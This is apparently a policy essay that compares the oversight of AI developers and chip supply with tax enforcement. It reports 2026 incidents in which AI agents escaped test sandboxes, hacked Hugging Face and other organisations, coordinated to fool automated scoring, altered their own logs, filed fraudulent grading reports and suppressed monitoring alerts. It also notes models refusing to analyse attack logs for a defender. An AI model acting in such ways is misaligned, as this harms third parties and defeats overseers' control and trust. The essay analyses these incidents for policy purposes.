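Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in an October 2026 Newsroom America article, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. This argument directly conflicts with oversight through chokepoints. A government can monitor AI more easily if everyone has to go through a few companies, but those companies then also decide who may use the technology and hold records of what millions of people ask it. Someone who values cash because it leaves no record might value a local model for the same reason.

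The capability lag also shows how much people give up by refusing to depend on a closed provider. For most work, a delay of a few months matters little. But the memory calculation suggests that the gain in independence is less equal. A university or company can run GLM-5.3 on its own server, while a household with a gaming computer has to use a much smaller model or go to a host. Open weights spread power from a handful of companies to a much larger number of organisations, and to individuals mainly for everyday tasks.

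Open weights also let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission, and AISI needs them for some of its safety research. But they reveal much less about how the developer made the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition requires. An outside researcher can test such a model for dangerous abilities, but may be unable to check the developer's claims about its training. If the researcher finds something dangerous, the developer can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one.

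Both sides of the debate over open models have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, which run on chips his company sells. Dario Amodei, who wants more caution, is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. According to Mozilla, the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban on publishing weights would have left every existing copy in use, and it would not have applied to Moonshot or Zhipu, which make the leading open models.

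## AI companies' in-house work: disclosures and incident records

People who run open-weight models privately are hard to count because there are so many of them. The largest AI developers are few and well known, but much of their work also has no third party reporting it. A developer that trains and tests models in its own data centres has no outside cloud provider to report its activity, just as a self-employed person has no employer to report his income.

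In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025, companies held about 80 percent of the computing power, up from about 40 percent in 2019. Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have built large data centres for their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on renting. Google also rents computing to Anthropic, so it could give a regulator a third-party report on Anthropic, but its reports on its own training runs would be self-reports.

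When an AI developer rents computing power, the cloud provider knows how much the developer used, but not what its models did. Part of the research environment in which OpenAI lost control of its models in July 2026 ran in a commercial cloud, but the alerts described in OpenAI's technical report came from the company's own monitoring tools. A cloud provider's billing records would look much the same whether or not a test had gone wrong, because the chips would be about as busy in both cases.

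### Disclosure duties at the end of 2026

Three laws require the largest developers to disclose safety information. All three use the amount of computation in training to decide whom they cover.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since August 2025 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue |
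| Deadline for reporting an incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Developers covered by the California law must also publish a report on each new model, and the larger ones must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has sections on recognising a critical safety incident and reporting it to outsiders.

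California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU Act is weaker on in-house use because its duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product the company sells and don't affect people's rights.

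Developers report nearly all of this themselves. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, but no other company files a report that officials could compare with the developer's. Outsiders sometimes review a developer's documents, as when the testing organisation METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on automating AI research. Reviewers can find weak reasoning this way, but they would need access to the company's records to find an omitted incident.

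The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report to California only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running in July. The text of the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking ability is designed to elicit deception. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a much broader definition, which includes events that "could have caused harm". Reports of near misses might alert an authority to a dangerous pattern before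 anyone got hurt.

### Capability that training thresholds miss

A developer can gain capability without doing much more training. One way is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 151 million, and that each exchange contains 1,000 tokens. The computation is

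6 × 10¹¹ × 1.51 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP.

That is less than 1 percent of the EU threshold and less than 0.1 percent of the American ones. The company would also need a base model, and the computation used to train it would count under the law. But the stronger model's training run, which made its answers worth copying, would count only towards the other developer's total.

Developers can also spend more computation on inference. A training threshold counts a model once, whether its developer runs one copy or ten thousand. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. They were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents together reached milestones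 none could have reached alone. This extra ability did not come from a larger training run.

These gaps matter most for smaller developers and for models just below a threshold. They don't explain why so few incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had to be reported, since both companies are large enough for the laws to cover them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

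OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. After a more serious alert on July 5, they took the affected system offline and fixed some weaknesses. Hacking tests resumed two days later. The company had records of the problem, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

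Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

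OpenAI made the connection on July 20 through a process much like matching. While investigating a new alert, its staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and other credentials in files the agents left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Identifying the attacker required both companies' records. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, ten days after the break-in began. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI published its technical report on August 26.

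In this case, the victim, Hugging Face, reported the incident. Tax authorities rarely get such reports, because no individual loses enough from a neighbour's undeclared income to investigate it. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and it faced about 700 agents over more than two days. It also needed AI to read the attack logs. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the logs because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. A smaller organisation facing a single agent might not have noticed the attack.

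### The intrusions that Anthropic found

Such an intrusion can stay hidden for months. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on July 23. The next day, it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

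Anthropic began notifying the organisations on July 27. The first two it reached had not detected anything. In one incident, a public software site automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. An outside party had therefore detected part of the incident, but the removal didn't lead to any public report about Anthropic.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Its first search had missed a group of records, which staff noticed while preparing files for an outside investigation that METR had not yet started. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

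| Incident | Who noticed first | Who made it public first | Time from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | Anthropic, on July 24 | Anthropic, on July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Fourth intrusion by a Claude model | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, on September 9 | 7 to 8 months |

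A 15-day deadline would have made little difference to the last two delays, because it starts only when the company finds out, and most of the wait came before that. To get faster reports, a law would also have to require developers to search their records regularly.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were not in a simulation and had behaved recklessly. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The first account was probably honest, but it also suited the company better, and outsiders had no records they could use to challenge it.

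Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on August 4 the UK government's AISI disclosed a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic could not have kept that incident to itself, because the institute was running the model.

### What METR added

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

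They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face's investigation had suggested that they were trying to get the answers to their test. This is more worrying than ordinary copying for anyone relying on a developer's own tests, because an agent that can fool the scorer can make a bad result look good.

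The agents also researched ways to change the records of their own actions. In roughly 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated, they had succeeded in a few places, though only on a small scale. Unlike wages, which can't alter the payroll that records them, a model can sometimes alter the logs of its own test. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a later case in which a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. At Anthropic, some of the new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A company can therefore give a regulator a false report without knowing it.

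METR's independence had limits. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from its report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. Unlike a tax auditor, METR also needs companies to invite it in. It admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgements about wording and redactions, although it stands by its findings.

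Critics of these terms want investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as plane crash investigators, and want companies to be legally required to admit them after serious incidents. METR also wants more access in future. According to The Decoder, a thorough investigation would let outsiders run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows some of this. METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

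### Incidents disclosed and incidents known

OpenAI expanded its voluntary disclosures after outside researchers revealed an incident it had not disclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a security incident.

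No law clearly required it to report the posts. The Next Web points out that the posts fitted none of the EU code's categories well, since they caused no obvious security breach or serious harm. They also had no victim with a strong reason to complain. The same is true of many in-house failures that a regulator might want to know about, such as a model that hides its mistakes from the staff testing it.

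OpenAI published a reporting framework later in September, along with six incidents. Forlini notes that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still keep incidents to itself (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and the company discovered it in September.

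In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California claims that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). On those figures, about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI knew about were missing from its public account.

This is the nearest thing so far to a misreporting rate for in-house work, but it isn't comparable with the 55 percent for American business income. A taxpayer has a legal duty to declare income, while OpenAI had no general duty to publish these incidents. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the company and the state may not count incidents in the same way. They also leave out incidents OpenAI had not found. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September 26 that OpenAI and Anthropic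 were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most of those may turn out to be trivial. Judging by the 80 and the 27, a company may tell investigators much more than it tells the public.

A developer's silence was also weak evidence that it had had no incidents. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls, and warned that other developers might have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

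### The case for voluntary disclosure

The companies can argue that voluntary disclosure worked. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI understand its own alerts, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic then told organisations about intrusions that they had not detected and might never have discovered. OpenAI also let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure within weeks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which an OpenAI spokesperson calls the company's response "extensive and transparent" and says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

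If the most open company is the first to be sued, others may decide to look less carefully or publish less. METR had the same concern when it drafted its report.

Critics reply that the companies chose what to disclose and when. Attorney General Rob Bonta says nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable," and the alerts in May, June and early July support that view. Boone adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

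The order of events supports the critics. OpenAI went public after its victim did, and confirmed the wiki posts after outside researchers had found them. Anthropic searched for incidents because of OpenAI, and found its fourth because METR was coming. Both companies then disclosed a lot, some of it damaging, but in each case an outsider had started the process, as the tax evidence would suggest.

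Penalties could strengthen that pressure, but the basic ones in California's suit are small. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company much more.

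The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. But the EU's AI Act may not apply. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think such tests fall under the Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

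The companies can reasonably argue that these were laboratory tests, and that a law punishing them would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. The Commission could answer that a test is no longer a laboratory test once the model breaks into real companies. That answer isn't conclusive, because the exception for real-world testing seems meant for planned trials, and nobody planned these break-ins. The exemption also depends on whether a model is already on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, belongs to a family of models that OpenAI sells. The exemption could therefore cover the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

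## Checking activity that no third party reports

A tax authority can still act on income that no employer or local bank reports. It can persuade other countries to make their banks report the income, collect the tax before the money reaches the taxpayer, send inspectors, reward informers, or look for wealth that a taxpayer's declared income doesn't explain. Each method has some counterpart in AI oversight. Researchers have the best measurements of the first method's effects, because governments tried it twice against offshore bank accounts, with very different results.

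### Offshore accounts

In the 2000s, French banks told the French tax authority how much interest their French customers earned, but Swiss banks didn't. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that owners left around 90 percent of offshore wealth undeclared before the 2010s.

In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days, every haven had promised to do so. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, count more than 300 treaties signed by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between two havens, which did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

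Even a treaty with the right country helped only a little. The French authority could ask Switzerland about a particular person if it already had a well-documented suspicion, but it couldn't ask for a list of French customers. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, though a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

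To see how savers responded, Johannesen and Zucman used confidential data on the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens. They estimated

log D = α + βS + γ + θ + ε,

where D is the deposits of one country's residents in one haven in a given quarter, and S is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. The term γ captures lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as distance, θ captures whatever affected all deposits in that quarter, such as the financial crisis, and ε is what remains unexplained. The estimate of β was −0.116. Since e^−0.116 is about 0.89, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Johannesen and Zucman assume that tax evaders owned around half of the deposits, which would mean that evaders withdrew about 22 percent of theirs.

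Most of that money apparently went to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 percent in each haven that had no treaty with it, but didn't rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed nineteen. Secret recordings revealed that the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

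The second attempt left far fewer places to hide money. In 2017 and 2018, more than 100 countries and territories, including all the large offshore centres, began sending one another bank data every year without waiting for a request. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark receives each year with Danish tax returns and bank transfers. They estimate that Danes brought home about 40 percent of the wealth they would otherwise have kept hidden abroad and began to declare another 20 percent. A further 10 percent is still undeclared, but the tax authority can now see it.

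Boas and colleagues add these together and conclude that the exchange reduced the offshore tax gap by about 70 percent. Denmark will collect the tax behind ten of those 70 points only if it audits the people concerned. Mistakes in the foreign reports and differences in tax rates make it hard to correct the returns automatically.

The remaining 30 percent is about ten times the noncompliance rate researchers find for income that domestic third parties report. One reason is that some foreign banks don't send the reports they should. When Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, they found no report in close to 30 percent of cases. Denmark can't easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's government gains no tax by doing so on Denmark's behalf.

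The worldwide estimate relies heavily on this Danish result. In their central scenario, Alstadsæter and colleagues assume that banks fail to report 30 percent of offshore wealth and that its owners evade tax on 90 percent of that, as they did before the exchange:

0.30 × 0.90 = 27 percent.

If owners evade tax on only half of the unreported wealth, the figure is 15 percent. If they evade tax on all of it, and on a tenth of the reported wealth as well, it is 37 percent. All three figures are far below 90 percent, so it seems safe to say that offshore evasion fell a great deal, though the size of the fall is uncertain. But Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, warns that countries less able to use the data may not do as well as Denmark.

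Savers also moved into property, which the exchange didn't cover. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research suggesting that owners may have converted about a quarter of the financial wealth they used to hold offshore into real estate. Others gained from rules about who has to report. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man and found that the rules excused it from reviewing 81 percent of the wealth held there by residents of participating countries. The duty passed to smaller entities, some of which, according to Parrinello, have so few owners that third-party reporting effectively becomes self-reporting.

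### Allied rules on AI chips

The American chip rule of November 2026 looks more like the 2009 treaties than the 2017 exchange. One country wrote it, it has special requirements for five named countries, and customers can look for computing that it doesn't cover. The tax evidence suggests that adding countries to such a list one at a time mostly moves the activity elsewhere, until so few alternatives remain that stopping or complying is easier than moving.

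Congress is considering a more forceful approach one step earlier in the supply chain, to the machines that make chips. The MATCH Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies have comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing this equipment. If an ally doesn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from that country. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which dominates the market for the most advanced machines that print circuits onto chips. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reports that the Dutch government is trying to keep the bill out of the annual defence act, and Stan (2026) describes a similar Dutch position in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*.

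Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," and that Europe's existing controls have no leaks, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news report that relays Politico.

The offshore evidence partly supports each side. The Americans are right that a control with gaps may only redirect trade. But the havens that signed treaties under threat in 2009 often did the minimum, and a government that thinks a rule was forced on it has little reason to investigate its own companies. Agreement should be easier on chipmaking machines than on bank accounts, because any country can license a bank but very few can make these machines. The number of countries that would have to agree on cloud computing is somewhere in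 between.

### Acting at the source

Withholding works even if the taxpayer is dishonest, because the withheld money never reaches her. The United States threatened to use it to get reports from banks it couldn't inspect. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 requires foreign financial institutions to report on their American customers or face withholding taxes. Boas and colleagues note that almost all of the institutions agreed to report.

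Withholding can still miss income that its rules exempt. In 2005, the European Union introduced a tax on the interest that its residents earned in tax havens, but exempted accounts held through shell companies. Alstadsæter and colleagues report that the use of shell companies then increased.

For open-weight models, the nearest counterpart to tax withholding is filtering the training data, which also requires no report on the user. A developer can, for instance, leave out texts on dangerous biology before training a model and publishing its weights. The usual safeguards train a model to refuse questions it could answer, and a user can remove that refusal with further training. If the model never learned the material, the user has to find it and train the model on it, which should take more skill.

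But someone who already has the missing texts can supply them, so filtering is most useful against people who lack expertise. It is also much easier to apply to a narrow subject than to hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge of software. A filter affects only the models of developers who use it. People can still use unfiltered models they have already downloaded, or they can choose a rival's model, much as European savers chose exempt shell companies.

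Manufacturers can also build safeguards into chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The draft allows for inspections, which correspond to audits; company statements, which correspond to self-reports; or signals from the chips, which are close to third-party reports. The bill's effect would depend greatly on which method the government chose.

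The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip can't be farther away than

distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away (300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2), so it isn't in China. Real networks are slower than light, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved.

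In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's actions soon made his account more believable. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), the company is also creating the post of compliance chief, who will report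 to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board.

Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the tool, and that the research centre CSET puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. The tool covers 100,000 chips, and the estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies that about ten times as many have reached China.

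Those 100,000 are also unlikely to be the chips that most need checking, because a smuggler has no reason to run the software. This matters less than it would in tax enforcement, because Nvidia knows which chips it has made and could notice if one never responded. But chips also stop responding when they break, or when a customer keeps them offline for security. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips were unresponsive for such reasons, investigators would have 5,000 harmless cases to sort through, and 1,000 stolen chips could easily go unnoticed among them.

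### Inspectors

An inspector can check a taxpayer without a third party's report, but may still miss what the taxpayer has hidden. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023) describes research on Americans whom the IRS had audited at random shortly before a policy change led them to report foreign bank accounts. The audits had missed the offshore wealth of 93 percent of them. Some of these people may have opened their accounts after the audit, but normal turnover couldn't explain a figure that high. The IRS did better in a sample of ordinary, targeted audits of the very richest taxpayers, where it found more noncompliance than its statistical method had implied for the whole group.

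AI regulators have an advantage here because there are so few large developers that an authority could inspect them all. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The evaluators could see tests as they happen, while approval before release would do little about a model that had escaped from a test months earlier, as an OpenAI model did in July. None of the main bills was law in early December, according to the newsletter Transformer.

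The 93 percent figure is a reason for caution about both approaches. Those auditors had legal powers and access to the taxpayer, but nothing in the papers they examined pointed to the foreign account. An evaluator at an AI company would depend on the company's logs in the same way. Anthropic overlooked a group of records when it searched its own files for intrusions, and an outside evaluator could do the same. Besides a desk in the building, an evaluator would probably need the right to search all the records and talk to staff without a manager present.

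Inspection also depends on budgets. GAO found that IRS audit rates fell at every income level between 2010 and 2019, even though the agency's legal powers stayed much the same. Officials attributed the decline mainly to reduced staffing after funding cuts. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than a government does, and a small one could soon depend on the developers to explain what it was inspecting.

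Chips are simpler to inspect, because the task is mostly counting. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 93 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. That works only if the operator can't prepare, and an operator who knows the date has time to hide a problem. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to require the checks, and would let it choose a method that involved no inspections.

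### Insiders and customers

Insiders can expose false third-party reports. Credit Suisse agreed in a plea deal with the US Department of Justice to disclose all accounts held by Americans from 2014 onwards. According to Alstadsæter and colleagues, whistleblowers revealed that the bank was still helping clients keep more than $300 million in secret accounts.

Leaks have also revealed who owns hidden wealth. Researchers linked data leaked from HSBC's Swiss subsidiary and other evidence to Scandinavian tax records, and found that the richest 0.01 percent of households owned about half of the offshore wealth. A random sample of 25,000 households would contain only two or three of these households.

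An AI company's staff could likewise reveal incidents that it had kept out of its reports. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't pay these employees for reporting. The American tax award of 15 to 30 percent can be large because the unpaid tax bill is large. If somebody had exposed the 80 incidents in California's suit against OpenAI, 30 percent of the basic penalties of $400,000 would have been $120,000, which isn't much for a well-paid researcher who might never work in the industry again. Awards would have to be a share of much larger penalties, or a fixed sum that didn't depend on the fine.

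Insiders can help only when several people know what happened. They are therefore useful for checking in-house work and for catching a cloud or API provider that files false reports, but not for checking a person who runs an open-weight model alone.

Some governments also reward customers who ask for a receipt, with a refund or a lottery ticket, so that the seller has to record the sale. But if a tradesman offers 10 percent off a $10,000 kitchen for cash without paperwork, the household needs a reward worth more than $1,000 to insist on a receipt. Rewards should therefore work better in shops, where purchases are small and sellers don't bargain with each customer.

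AI users could report a provider in a similar way, but only for things they can see. A kitchen buyer knows she paid and got no receipt, but the engineer whose requests Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude thought Moonshot's own model was answering, so had nothing to report. A reward might work better for security researchers who look for such problems from outside, like those who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki.

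### Indirect signs

A tax authority can question a trader who declares a small income but buys an expensive house, even if none of his customers filed a report. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate how much wealth people hold offshore. Suppose a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank. American statisticians record that a foreigner owns the shares. French statisticians don't see them, and Swiss statisticians leave them out because no Swiss resident owns them. Worldwide, countries therefore record more liabilities to foreigners than claims on foreigners. Alstadsæter and colleagues use this gap, among other data, to estimate that households held $12 trillion in financial wealth offshore at the end of 2022.

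Bank reports for 2021 came to $12 trillion, the same as the estimate for the participating countries that year. Alstadsæter and colleagues show that the match is partly a coincidence, because the reports included a good deal of money that belonged to companies and missed some that belonged to households. The match therefore doesn't show that the banks reported everything. Anyone who compares the number of chips sold with the number installed has to watch for the same problem, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make the two totals agree.

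Indirect signs can also identify individuals if an authority collects enough data. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed requiring American banks to report the yearly inflows and outflows of any account with more than about $600 passing through it. Tax officials could have compared those flows with declared income. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposed the plan, says the government withdrew it after objections from both parties. The group also warns that keeping so much data is dangerous. An IRS contractor leaked tax records to the press in 2019, and the agency has posted the personal information of 120,000 taxpayers on its website. Records of what people ask an AI model would be at least as sensitive.

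For AI, the most obvious indirect sign is electricity use, which reveals only large installations. The November rule requires a licence at about 760 H100 chips, which would draw about 1.1 megawatts with cooling, as much as roughly 950 American homes. A utility would notice a new customer of that size, but an inspector would still have to visit to find out what the chips were doing.

Another approach is to check a step that comes after the AI has been used. To make a dangerous virus, a person would generally need genetic material as well as instructions, and many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Those companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This *synthesis screening* can catch a harmful order whether the customer got the instructions from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

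Screening has the same weakness as the first tax treaties, since a customer refused by one supplier can look for another that doesn't check. It is also less reliable for sequences unlike any on the list, and AI that designs new proteins could make such sequences more common. A rule that covered every supplier would deal with the first problem but not the second. The main burden on honest laboratories is an occasional delay while somebody confirms that they have a good reason for an order.

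### Reach and cost

The tools differ in which of the five activities they reach, and in who bears the cost.

| Tool | Activities it reaches | Privacy | Money and burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules across countries | Buying chips and renting cloud computing; API access if the rules include it | Foreign governments learn who the customers are | Providers pay to trace owners, and some small customers may lose service |
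| Filtering training data | Open-weight models and APIs, if the developer filters | None of the user's data | Developers pay for the filtering, and some biologists get a less useful model |
| Location checks on chips | Buying chips, and the hardware behind the other four activities but not its use | The location of equipment | Cheap for each chip, but customers must explain silent ones |
| Inspectors | In-house work, cloud providers and chip inventories | Trade secrets, and possibly users' conversations | Expensive specialists and a good deal of the company's time |
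| Whistleblowers | In-house work, and false reports by cloud and API providers | Colleagues' messages and company secrets | Cheap until a claim needs investigating, and some claims will be wrong |
| Electricity records | Large data centres, whoever owns them | Little for companies, much more if the checks extend to homes | Cheap, but many ordinary businesses would face questions |
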